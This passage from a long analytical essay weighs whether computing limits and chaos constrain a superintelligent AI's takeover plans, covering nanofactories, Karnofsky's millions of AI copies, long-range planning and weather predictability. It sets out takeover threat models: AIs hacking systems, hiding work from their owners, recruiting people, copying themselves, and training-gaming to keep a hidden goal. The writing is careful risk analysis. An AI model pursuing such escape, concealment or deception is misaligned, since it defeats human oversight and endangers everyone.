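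One example in the physicist's essay is open to this objection. In it, an employee of an AI company sets a password to keep an AI off the internet, then chats with the AI for a week. The physicist argues that the AI couldn't compute the password from the chat log well enough to guess it on the first try. One reader asked why the AI wouldn't look for a bug in the lock. The physicist agreed that this would be smarter, but said he only wanted an example of something an AI might want to do and couldn't.

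He had a better answer to the general objection. Suppose someone claims that an AI in a sealed box could kill everyone on Earth with a burst of gamma rays within a minute of starting up. A critic proves that this wouldn't work. The first person replies that the AI is far smarter than the critic and would think of something else. Anyone could defend any claim about an AI's powers this way, even a plainly false one, so the reply is no evidence that the AI has the claimed power.

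The comparison with computer security also supports this reply less than it seems to. Researchers earn money and publicity for attacks that work and seldom write about those that fail, so systems seem easier to break than they are. Many attacks on hardware need conditions that are hard to arrange outside a laboratory. The attacker in the password example succeeds by measuring the program and trying hundreds of times, but Yudkowsky's AI is supposed to succeed without that kind of experimentation.

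The two sides also disagree about who has to prove what. The physicist says that anyone who believes a workable plan exists should prove it rather than assume it. This is a fair demand of Yudkowsky, who expects a sufficiently powerful AI to kill everyone and so needs good reason to think that at least one plan would work. But someone who merely wants precautions doesn't have to produce a plan. The physicist doesn't claim that the difficulty of the calculations rules out a catastrophe, but a company that makes this claim about its AI should have to show that it holds for the other routes to catastrophe too.

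An estimate of the risk should consider both how many plans an AI has and whether they are likely to fail for the same reason. If an AI had ten plans, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be about 40 per cent. But if all ten required the AI to design new molecules without experiments, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and having ten might add little to the original 5 per cent. The security analogy is misleading if it leads people to count every additional plan as an independent chance. People who make this reply need to name plans that don't depend on the same difficult calculation.

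### The example of living cells

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give a more concrete reply about the nanofactory in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that microscopic factories must be possible because nature is full of them. Algae are about a thousandth of a millimetre across, run on sunlight, and can double their numbers in less than a day. They also contain ribosomes, the protein-building machinery that, with different instructions, makes the proteins of a porcupine or a fruit fly. Proteins can also build things out of other materials, as when they help to form bone and wood.

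This is a good argument against the claim that physics forbids such machines. The cells show that a factory can be tiny, copy itself, run on sunlight and follow instructions that someone could in principle rewrite. They may also save the AI some work, because an AI that starts with a natural protein already knows that the protein folds and does something useful, and can order the sequence without simulating any atoms. The critics sometimes write as though the AI would have to design every part from scratch.

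But we can't infer from this example how much computing it would take to design a different machine. Evolution tested proteins by producing them in living organisms, which either survived or didn't. The proteins folded physically, so nothing had to simulate the folding, and these trials ran in enormous numbers of organisms over billions of years. An AI that works without experiments has to replace the trials with predictions, and the trials' eventual success doesn't show that the predictions would take little computing.

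Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in effect, that evolution is a very bad designer, so a good one would need far fewer trials. A mutation that gives its carriers a 3 per cent advantage will usually die out, and if it survives, it takes 768 generations on average to spread through a population of 100,000. Evolution also has trouble with changes that help only in combination. If five genes are each present in a tenth of the population, only one organism in 100,000 has all five, too few for natural selection to favour the combination even if it is very useful. The nerve that controls a giraffe's larynx runs down the whole neck and back up, about fifteen feet. It does so because a direct route would have taken several simultaneous changes, each useless without the others, whereas an engineer could make them all at once.

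The number of trials evolution needed is a poor guide to the number an intelligent designer would need. Human engineers have produced engines and computer chips in far less time than evolution's billions of years. But they used prototypes and measurements, so their success doesn't show whether a designer could manage with almost no trials.

The argument also becomes weaker as the machines become less like living things. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers could improve on biology by using stronger materials. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between the carbon atoms in diamond. They explain that this weakness helped evolution, because a small change to a protein often produces a slightly different protein that still works. Tightly bonded structures offer fewer such small improvements, so evolution rarely produced them. This reasonably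 explains why there are no diamond bacteria, but it also means that nature provides no working example of one. Algae, which live in water and take minerals from it, don't show that a diamond-like machine could copy itself in open air, and its designer would have much less to work from.

Their own historical example shows how long it can take to get from a natural example to a machine. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that cells store information in DNA using about 50 atoms per bit. He calculated that at 100 atoms per bit, all the books in the world, about 10^15 bits, would fit into a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide. He was right that storage could shrink enormously, but more than sixty years later, a two-terabyte memory card holds 1/57 of that amount in a storage element several times wider than his cube. Engineers got that far by making and testing many generations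 of devices.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a machine can be physically possible and still be beyond the first smarter-than-human AIs. Their best guess is that a superintelligence could work out the engineering, because they see it as mostly a problem of thinking and expect testing to be quick. Yudkowsky has cited AlphaFold in support of a similar view. Critics disagree with this guess, and the existence of algae doesn't settle the dispute. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't rest their case on it. The takeover scenario in their book leaves out general-purpose molecular manufacturing because they think a superintelligence could defeat humanity without it.

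## The view that the limits rule out some plans but not the danger

The physicist who puts the chance of an intractable step in the nanofactory plan above 99 per cent doesn't think this necessarily makes world domination intractable. He doubts that a real AI would choose a plan with these weaknesses, and he recommends examining more promising plans in the same way.

The physicist, who publishes as titotal, wrote a later post, *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), about attempts to build diamond-like structures atom by atom. One reader complained that it barely dealt with the risk from AI. Titotal replied that he had looked into one method Yudkowsky proposed and had never claimed to debunk the risk as a whole.

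Readers of that post disagreed about how reassuring the failure of one plan should be. One imagined a passenger who keeps warning that a ship will sink because its boilers will blow up. When an engineer shows that the boilers are sound, the passenger predicts that the ship will run aground instead. The passenger may be right, but the others on board now have some reason to take the warnings less seriously. Another answered that the real worry was a saboteur aboard, who could do many things besides blowing up the boilers.

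How much ruling out one plan reduces the danger depends on how good a hostile superintelligence's other options are. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of making the nanofactory plan work, independently of those options. Someone who thinks the other options have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding should lower their estimate of the overall danger from 95 to 90 per cent on learning that the nanofactory is impossible. If they give the other options a 40 per cent chance, their estimate should fall from 70 to 40 per cent.

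The nanofactory matters most to Yudkowsky's claim that everyone could die without warning. A machine that copies itself from air and sunlight could build new computers for the AI, which would no longer need people to run mines, chip factories or power stations. The AI could then attack as soon as the machine worked. If the first nanofactory takes years of laboratory work, the AI depends on human industry in the meantime, and people have time to notice what it is doing. Limits on computing power could therefore rule out a sudden, secret takeover even if an AI could still win slowly.

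### A billion years to think

A commenter on titotal's post proposed a thought experiment to test how much pure thought could achieve. In it, 10,000 of the smartest human engineers and scientists, who have perfect memories and never die, spend a billion years trying to design nanotechnology. To approximate the position of an AI in a hurry, they get only 10^30 FLOP for all their simulations, about 30,000 years of work for the largest scientific supercomputer. They can also run only the experiments that the AI could run, which include almost none of interest. The commenter gives the team about a 40 per cent chance of success and adds that a superintelligence might be even more capable.

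Another participant, who runs a company trying to develop Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, thinks the team would certainly fail. This critic offers a different puzzle, in which a billion years of thought wouldn't help the team guess how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back.

The comparison is unfair to the team in one respect, because the team knows the laws that govern molecules and has a large scientific literature to reason from, while it has no information about the number of fingers. The critic's better point is that the team couldn't check its results without a laboratory. It might come up with many models of how molecules behave that all fit most of the published measurements. Some of those measurements are wrong, and the team couldn't tell which ones to discard or which model to trust.

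The 40 per cent figure is an intuition. The commenter thinks that, without strong evidence to the contrary, anything physically possible has perhaps an even chance of being achievable with enough intelligence. On this view, the same team could probably have worked out nearly all of today's inventions from what people knew in 1900, often by making the first version much sturdier than necessary. The critic replies that today's inventions include only the ideas that turned out to work. Nobody knows whether engineers can get from present technology to a nanofactory, so the odds of building one could be much worse than they were for the aeroplane.

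The commenter also thinks the question is fairly unimportant, because weaker AIs will have made humanity obsolete before anyone builds one as capable as this team.

### Takeover without exotic technology

In another forum debate, a participant assumes for the sake of argument that exotic nanotechnology doesn't exist, and still thinks a hostile superintelligence could defeat humanity. The participant admits to not having thought very hard about the strategy, but guesses that the AI could earn or steal a lot of money and break into almost every computer system within days or weeks. It could then pay, trick or threaten people into working for it, and attack humanity with technology close to what already exists.

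An opponent objected that such an attack would destroy the economy that keeps the AI running. Without people, the electricity grid would fail within days, and the robots would soon break down for lack of parts. The first participant replied by describing a world where everyone has died and one AI remains, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip with its own solar panel and controls two robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from empty buildings, and each new chip runs another copy of the AI. Solar panels can last 30 years, which gives the copies time to start rebuilding industry. The opponent accepted that this could work, though slowly and painfully.

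That concession depends on a human-level AI being able to run on about one chip. If it needed a data centre, two robots and a solar panel couldn't keep it running. So a limit on computing power could rule out this scenario too, even though the scenario doesn't require simulating molecules.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, argues that AIs could defeat humanity even if they were no cleverer than people. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. His post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, covers only whether AIs could do this, not why they would want to.

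Karnofsky's case rests on how many copies of an AI could run at once. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes about 10^30 FLOP and that running it takes about 10^14 FLOP/s. The computing used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the AI could therefore use the same amount of computing to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run on less computing power.

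The result depends heavily on Karnofsky's estimate of how much computing power each AI needs. If each copy needed a thousand times more, there would be about 300,000 of them, as many as the staff of a very large company. The AIs would also start out on computers whose owners could switch them off. Karnofsky expects them to get round this by recruiting people to rent property and servers for them, or by hiding what they are doing on their owners' machines. He also thinks that allowing only a few AIs would not be enough to prevent the danger, because a single one that escaped could copy itself onto all the computing power that others had left unused.

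The billion-year thought experiment is also generous by his figures. Its 10,000 people have ten trillion years of thinking time between them, which would take an AI about 3 × 10^34 FLOP at 10^14 FLOP/s. That is more than 30,000 times what the commenter allows for the simulations. An AI with only 10^30 FLOP for both thinking and simulations would need to think far more efficiently than Karnofsky's AIs to match the team. The 40 per cent is therefore a poor guide to what the first powerful AIs could design. But if nobody stopped them, Karnofsky's AIs could do research towards a nanofactory the way people do, with laboratories and human help, rather than by thought alone.

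Breaking into other people's computers wouldn't require simulating molecules or brains either. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky writes that, as far as he can tell, weaknesses in computer security are common, and a hacker needs only moderate skill to discover plenty of them. But a takeover would also require holding on to computers and other resources against people trying to take them back.

### The limits of long-range planning

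The AIs in these scenarios would have to outwit people for months or years. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that greater intelligence would help much with this. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and at least parts of science, where people can judge a product, such as a program or a bridge design, on its own merits. But taking over the world would require long-term strategy, as running a company or a country does, and Barak and Edelman argue that nobody can be confident a long-term plan is good until someone has carried it out.

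Barak and Edelman's main reason is chaos, the growth of tiny differences in a system's starting state until nobody can predict its later state. The weather is the standard example. Large computer models forecast the next few days much better than simple rules do, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer, until the average weather for the time of year is just as good a guide. Barak and Edelman expect the same of economies and other situations involving many people. If they are right, an AI's greater ability would help it a lot with medium-range predictions and very little with longer-range ones.

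They also argue that the AI's opponents would be people with AI tools of their own. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. An AI engineer might be far better than an unaided human engineer, but they think an AI chief executive would have little if any advantage over a human one.

Barak and Edelman support this with Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, members of parliament about 0.7, and doctors about 1.2. They argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about 3 standard deviations above the average. But these scores cover only the normal human range, so they may be weak evidence about a machine far outside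 it.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, offers another explanation of the Swedish figures. If companies have to choose between intelligence and other useful qualities, such as charisma, their leaders won't be the most intelligent people available, even if intelligence helps people lead.

Heninger and Johnson accept that chaos limits what any intelligence can do. They compare three games. In noughts and crosses, people already play perfectly, so a cleverer player gains nothing. In chess, computers have a large advantage. In pinball, nobody can plan the next shot if the ball bounces more than a few times first, because its path is chaotic. An AI could still beat a person at pinball by reacting faster, or by keeping the ball away from the parts of the table where its path is hardest to predict.

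They conclude that a superintelligence's advantage over people with AI tools may be smaller than one might expect, but that Barak and Edelman haven't shown it to be close to zero. People do many things badly that don't seem inherently unpredictable, and intelligence still gives some advantage in chaotic systems, since good rules of thumb for them can be hard to find. As AI Impacts notes, someone who wanted to control the weather would have to adjust their actions every day as new uncertainties grew. An AI that revised its plans like this wouldn't need to foresee the whole course of a takeover. This answer works much better for a slow takeover than for Yudkowsky's, in which a single order of proteins sets off a chain of events that the AI has to predict in advance.

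Barak and Edelman also expect AI to excel at much of the work Karnofsky describes, such as hacking and research. They therefore have to reply that people's own AIs would cancel out the advantage, for example by helping to write much more software that is provably secure. Karnofsky fears that those AIs would side with the other AIs.

Barak and Edelman think people can avoid this by relying on AIs with only short-term goals. They admit that training might produce a long-term goal by accident, but expect preventing this to be easier than giving a long-term planner the right goals. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of their essay is less confident. An AI that acquired a long-term goal during training would have a reason to do well on every short-term task, because good performance would keep training from changing that goal. Its developers would see only a useful assistant, and they couldn't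 tell from the amount of computing power whether they could trust it.

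## How the difficulty of a problem can be estimated

The same task can look easy or hopeless depending on how good the result has to be. Titotal asked for the band gap of an unmeasured material to within 1 per cent, whereas Gwern accepted a tour of the world that was nearly the shortest. Anyone estimating difficulty has to set that standard first, then consider several other things that make a task easier or harder. These questions cover most of them, and they apply both to physical tasks, such as designing a molecule, and to cognitive ones, such as breaking into a computer.

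1. What output does the plan need, and how accurate must it be?
2. How does the computing grow with the size of the problem under the best known method, and what is the prefactor?
3. Is this a typical case of the problem or one of the hardest?
4. Does the problem have structure that a cleverer method could exploit?
5. What information is missing that no calculation could supply?
6. How fast do errors grow from one step to the next?
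7. Can anyone check the result and correct it before a mistake does harm?

Asking the questions in this order can save work. A farmer who wants to know the average rainfall in July doesn't need a forecast for each day, so it doesn't matter how fast errors in daily forecasts grow.

Suppose an AI is trying to break into a company's computers and needs an input that makes one of the company's programs misbehave. A 100-byte input can take about 10^241 values, so the AI can't try them all, but it needs only one that works. The program is probably a typical one, since the programmers weren't trying to set a hard puzzle. Programmers also tend to repeat the same kinds of mistakes, which gives the AI an idea of where to look. The AI may not know which version of the program the company runs, but if it can get a copy, it can test each idea in a fraction of a second and lose almost nothing when one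 fails.

The difficulty of a problem may depend more on whether the AI can check its answers than on how many possible answers there are. A protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^130 possible sequences, because each position can hold any of 20 amino acids. Judged by that number alone, designing a protein that binds a particular molecule should be easier than a problem with more possible answers. But the AI can't test a protein by running it, as it could a program, so it has to rely on an inexact calculation or wait for a laboratory test.

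Errors can add up or multiply over a series of steps. A robot that strays by up to a millimetre at each of 100 steps ends up at most 10 centimetres off course. If a single one-millimetre error instead grows by 10 per cent at every step, the robot ends up almost 14 metres off course.

### A budget of computing

A critic who claims that a calculation is too large for an AI needs an estimate of how much computing power the AI could get. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists xAI's Colossus as the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, with a performance of 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. It had 200,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP/s. At full speed, it would perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in a year.

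The largest machines have grown since then. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, projected that Colossus 2 would be the largest data center from July 2026, with the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. (Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic slightly ahead by electrical power, but some chips do more computing per watt than others.) At 10^15 FLOP/s for each H100, Colossus 2 could perform about 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP a year, five to six times as much as the original Colossus.

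That is a theoretical maximum. Programs rarely use every chip fully, and Epoch AI notes that a data center's average power draw is typically only 60 to 80 per cent of its capacity. A reasonable round figure for one very large data center is therefore 10^28 FLOP a year.

The figure is probably too generous for a lot of physics because it counts 16-bit arithmetic, which keeps only about three significant digits. Neural networks work well at this precision, but physical simulations often need 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits and runs much more slowly on AI chips. The speed of 10^18 FLOP/s for the largest scientific supercomputers is for 64-bit arithmetic, which is one reason it is so much lower.

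The available computing power will also grow. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, although it expects little further growth until late 2027. At the earlier pace, a hundredfold increase would take just under four years. Pilz and colleagues project a leading machine of 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s for 2030, about as much as all the AI chips sold through 2025 combined. An AI that had to hide its work from the machine's owners would get much less computing power.

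Whether 10^28 FLOP is enough depends on the scaling and the prefactor. Titotal's table assumed that a 128-core computer takes one minute to run an LDA calculation on 100 electrons. If that computer performs about 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, the calculation takes 3 × 10^14 FLOP. Since N^3 is a million when N is 100, the prefactor must be about 300 million. The following table shows the largest problem that a single calculation could handle with the whole year's budget.

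| Growth of the computing | 10^28 FLOP, prefactor of 1 | 10^28 FLOP, prefactor of 300 million | 10^30 FLOP, prefactor of 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| N^3 | N = 2 billion | N = 3.2 million | N = 15 million |
| N^4 | N = 10 million | N = 76,000 | N = 240,000 |
| 2^N | N = 93 | N = 64 | N = 71 |

Leaving out the prefactor would overestimate the size of the largest possible LDA calculation by a factor of several hundred. With N^4 growth, the budget is enough for 76,000 valence electrons, or about 19 small proteins without the surrounding water. That is far more than titotal's small computer could handle, but far fewer than a bacterium contains.

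### Pinball and the growth of errors

More computing power doesn't make up for missing information. Heninger (2023) demonstrates this in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* with a simplified pinball table. Three disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. A ball bounces among them without slowing down, and the player tries to keep it there for as long as possible.

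Two balls approach a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disk is round, they hit it where its surface faces slightly different directions, at least *d*/R radians apart. The bounce doubles this angle, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2*d*/R to each other. By the time they cross the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2L/R × *d* apart. With these measurements 2L/R is 5, so every bounce multiplies the distance between the paths by at least five.

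Suppose the player knows the ball's starting position to within the width of an atom, about 10^-10 metres. After 12 bounces, the error has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should hit the centre of the next disk might miss it.

More precise measurements extend predictions only slightly. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Placing it a thousand times more precisely adds about four, because the error grows about fivefold with each bounce and 5^4 is 625. A further thousandfold improvement, which reaches the width of an atom, adds about four more. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Heninger and Johnson point out that in chaotic systems generally, the length of a prediction grows only with the logarithm of the measurement's precision.

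A faster computer would not predict the ball's path any further, because the limit is how precisely the starting position is known. Anyone who knew it exactly could trace the path with a straightedge and compass. Knowing the position to within an atom's width, on a scale of 2 centimetres, takes about 28 bits of information, and each bounce uses up about 2.3 bits, so none remain after 12 bounces. A computer that continued past that point would calculate a precise path for a ball that had started in a slightly different place.

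Heninger says that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a rule of quantum physics, makes it impossible to place the ball more precisely than an atom's width. The principle would actually permit a precision of roughly 10^-17 metres for an 80-gram steel ball, although the atoms in the ball and the disks vibrate by much more than that. The mistake hardly affects the conclusion, since even this precision would add only about ten bounces.

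Someone who can't predict the ball's path may still be able to predict how often it hits each disk. Heninger and Johnson say that the statistics of fairly simple chaotic systems are often predictable, and that a superintelligence could work them out better than people can. In more complicated systems, the statistics themselves may change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos in the brain makes some human behavior impossible to predict.

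### Prediction and control

Heninger concludes more broadly from pinball that someone who cannot predict the outcome cannot plan a consistently successful strategy. But he also describes how professionals avoid the chaotic areas by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming it at a ramp that sends it back to the flippers. Several readers objected that this undermines his conclusion. His calculation does not include a player, and the 12-bounce limit applies to how far ahead the ball's path can be predicted, not to how many points a player can score.

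Other critics object that the argument would rule out human planning too. Much of the world is chaotic and people can't predict chaotic systems for long, yet they run railways and win wars. To show that a superintelligence could do little better, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities useful for planning. Anyone who expects science to keep making progress will find that hard to believe. But even if science does keep making progress, there may not be many undiscovered regularities in the particular areas that a takeover plan depends on, and the critics have not shown that there are.

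In practice, engineers can often control an unstable system that they can't predict for long, by measuring it repeatedly and correcting small errors before they grow. If the pinball player had a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre and a magnet under the table that could adjust the ball's path after every bounce, the error would grow to only about half a millimetre before each correction, and the player could keep the ball among the disks indefinitely. The camera would only have to supply about 2.3 bits of new information per bounce to make up for the precision lost.

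Experimental fusion reactors use fast feedback of this kind to hold a hot plasma in place, even though the plasma is turbulent. Some systems can be stabilized without measurements. For example, a rigid pendulum will balance upside down if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough. Speed can also replace prediction in dealing with people. A robot at the University of Tokyo beats people at rock-paper-scissors without predicting their choices, because a high-speed camera lets it see the shape a hand is forming and respond within milliseconds.

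Sensitivity to small changes can even reduce the effort needed to control a system, since a slight push at the right moment has a large effect later. But the controller has to know which push to give and needs sensors and actuators that are fast enough, and a one-shot plan provides almost none of these.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather forecasting offers a test of how firm a limit set by chaos is. The usual two-week limit on forecasts dates from 1966, when the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. In 1969 Edward Lorenz gave a reason, now known as the butterfly effect, to expect a strict limit. Errors in small weather systems grow faster than errors in large ones, so each improvement in measurement extends forecasts by less than the one before.

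This limit is stricter than the one in pinball, where every thousandfold improvement adds the same four bounces. For example, if the first improvement in weather measurement added a week to the forecast and each later one added half as much as the last, no number of improvements could add more than two weeks in total.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week figure using GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts the weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast from the best available reconstruction of the atmosphere and compared it with the weather that followed. They then worked out which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes and ran the forecast again. The final changes were about as large as the usual errors in such reconstructions.

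The adjusted starting states cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim matched the forecast to 32 days of weather, with adjustments so fine that they required 64-bit arithmetic. These forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and detectably better than the unadjusted ones for 33 days.

But Vonich and Hakim could do this only because they already knew the weather they were forecasting. They present the result as proof that such starting states exist, and leave open whether anyone could find them in time to make a real forecast. In their tests, small errors in GraphCast doubled about once a day. Small changes to the starting state can therefore greatly change a later forecast, so the long match may partly reflect how well they could adjust the starting state with hindsight.

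When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to a different network, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21 per cent on the fourth day, when GraphCast's was 62 per cent. Many of the adjustments must therefore have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they made small changes to GraphCast instead of the starting state, which improved its forecasts by a similar amount. They then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both networks' forecasts. This reduced the gap between the two networks' average improvements from 64 to 10 per cent. The resulting starting states may be closer to the real atmosphere, but finding them still requires knowing the weather that followed.

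These networks may also be a poor guide to the limit, because they don't reproduce the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They compared four versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps, errors grew much more like those in a physics-based model, but forecasts were useful for only two days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small-scale weather without learning its rapidly growing errors.

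Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly, which would make the atmosphere more predictable than meteorologists have thought. But in experiments by Hassanzadeh and colleagues on a simplified mathematical system with known equations, errors grew about eight times more slowly in a network given only the large, slow variables than in the system itself. Slow error growth in a network is therefore weak evidence of slow error growth in nature.

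Without hindsight, forecasters still face roughly the old limit. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, describe AI weather models as excellent up to about 15 days. They ran nine models for a simulated year, and the unstable ones blew up, drifted or lost the seasons. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) reports a network that forecasts weeks to months ahead in a single step, after training on more than 10,000 years of weather generated by another AI model. It does about as well as the existing system of the European weather centre, ECMWF. Forecasts that far ahead usually give the odds of an unusually warm or wet week, which is much less demanding than predicting the weather on a particular day.

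Hassanzadeh and colleagues say that AI weather models beat the best physics-based ones on many measures while using orders of magnitude less computing. Yet AI has not extended forecasts much further into the future. If computing had been the main obstacle to longer forecasts, such a large reduction should have extended them a great deal.

### Upper and lower bounds

Most estimates of a problem's difficulty are wide ranges, because the upper and lower bounds need different kinds of evidence. One method that solves the problem with a certain amount of computing is enough to establish that amount as an upper bound. Establishing a lower bound requires showing that no possible method, including those nobody has thought of, could solve the problem with less.

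Sorting is a rare case in which the lower and upper bounds are almost equal. In the worst case, each comparison between two items rules out at most half of the remaining possible orders, so any method that works by comparing items needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons to be sure of sorting a million of them. A standard method never needs more than 19 million. The proof of the lower bound covers only methods that compare items. If the items are different whole numbers below ten million, a computer can put each one in a numbered slot and read the slots in order, without comparing any of them.

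People often mistake the resources one method needs for the minimum that any method would need. According to an older estimate that Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite, forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10^30 years of data. AI weather models do it with about 40 years. The estimate was for a method that searches the records for a day almost identical to today and checks what happened next, and such days are extremely rare. A neural network instead learns general patterns, some of them from similar weather in other parts of the world. Similarly, storing the wavefunction of table salt would take 10^84 numbers, but density functional theory makes it possible to calculate the salt's properties without storing the wavefunction.

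Upper bounds can mislead as well. A method that works well on familiar cases doesn't establish an upper bound for a new task until someone has checked that it is accurate enough for that task. Knowing that a solution exists doesn't establish one either. Vonich and Hakim's adjusted starting states exist, but no known method can find them in advance, however much computing power it uses.

By titotal's figures, a GW calculation on 10,000 electrons would take about 19,000 years on a small computer. The only easily proved lower bound is the time needed to read in the positions of the atoms, which is a fraction of a second. Formal hardness results, including those for electrons, don't close such gaps because they concern worst cases. We therefore have to judge where the true difficulty lies in that range, based on how long people have looked for a better method and how much of the problem's structure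 they have left unused.

Missing information gives much firmer lower bounds on a problem's difficulty, because it limits every method equally. No program can predict the thirtieth bounce of a pinball from 28 bits of information about its starting position. A critic who can identify a fact that a plan needs and the AI has no way to learn therefore has a stronger argument than one who calculates how much computing power a simulation would take. But the critic also has to show that the AI couldn't take another measurement.

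## How hard it is to design molecular machines by calculation

Anyone who designs a molecular machine has to answer mechanical questions, such as whether an arm is stiff enough to hold a tool steady, and chemical ones, such as whether two carbon atoms will stay on a surface when the tool pulls away. Crude models are often enough for the mechanical questions. The chemical ones depend on how electrons behave, and critics say there isn't enough computing power to calculate that.

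### The ladder of methods

Chemists have several ways to calculate how molecules behave, and the more accurate ones usually need much more computing. The simplest is a classical force field, which treats atoms as balls joined by springs. The computing it needs grows no faster than about the square of the number of atoms, so it can handle millions of them. But it leaves out the electrons, so chemists have to set the strength of each spring beforehand, using experiments or more accurate calculations. In an ordinary force field the springs never break, so it can't simulate chemical reactions.

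Density functional theory (DFT) includes the electrons, and the work grows as about N^3. Its accuracy depends on the functional, the formula a chemist chooses from hundreds to approximate a term that nobody knows exactly. Hybrid functionals are usually more accurate than basic ones, but the work grows as N^4 or faster.

Coupled cluster theory starts from an approximation in which each electron responds only to the average position of the others. It then corrects for the ways pairs, triples and larger groups of electrons avoid one another. Including every group would make the answer exact. The usual version, CCSD(T), treats pairs in full and estimates the effect of triples. The amount of computing it needs grows as N^7, where N is the size of the molecule, so doubling the size takes 128 times as much computing. The computing needed for an exact solution grows exponentially with N.

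Chemists say a calculated energy has "chemical accuracy" if it is within about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol) of the true value. At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol in a reaction's energy barrier makes the predicted speed of the reaction wrong by a factor of about five. An error of 5 kcal/mol makes it wrong by a factor of about 4,600.

*Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares several popular functionals on a standard set of 55 chemical tests. The DFT errors in this table are weighted averages over those tests.

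| Method | Growth of the computing | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Classical force field | N to N^2 | Depends on how well the springs fit the molecule |
| DFT, basic functionals | N^3 | 5.6 to 8.4 kcal/mol |
| DFT, hybrid functionals | N^4 | 3.2 to 6.4 kcal/mol |
| Coupled cluster, CCSD(T) | N^7 | About 1 kcal/mol for well-behaved molecules |
| Exact solution | Exponential | None, for a given set of orbitals |

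### What the hardness proof covers

This trade-off seems unavoidable. *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory* (Schuch and Verstraete, 2007) proves that a fast way to compute the exact functional would also give a fast way to solve every problem in QMA, the quantum version of NP, and therefore every problem in NP. A quantum computer can quickly check a proposed solution to a problem in QMA, but it probably can't always find one quickly. So a fast and exact functional almost certainly doesn't exist.

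The proof constructs an unusual material. Schuch and Verstraete imagined electrons on a grid, with a separate magnetic field at every site, and chose the strengths and directions of the fields to encode an arbitrary hard problem in the electrons' behavior. They also required an accuracy that becomes stricter as the number of electrons grows, though they say that much lower accuracy is usually enough in practice.

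Later work extends the result but doesn't make it much more relevant to engineers. *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (2021) proves hardness for electrons restricted to a fixed set of orbitals, without tailored magnetic fields. But it leaves open whether the exact functional is still hard to compute for the electron densities of lowest-energy states, which are the ones chemists usually care about.

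A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be manageable in practice. In an appendix to their paper, Schuch and Verstraete prove that finding the best answer with the Hartree–Fock method, the simple approximation from which coupled cluster starts, is NP-hard. Yet chemists run Hartree–Fock calculations every day and usually get a good enough answer. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (2013) says that worst-case complexity "does not give any indication of the distance from the wall".

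### How hard real molecules are

In *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (2022), Lee, Lee and colleagues examined whether quantum computers will be exponentially faster than ordinary ones at finding the lowest energy of a molecule's electrons. This could be true only if typical molecules are exponentially hard for the best ordinary methods, and the researchers found no evidence that they are.

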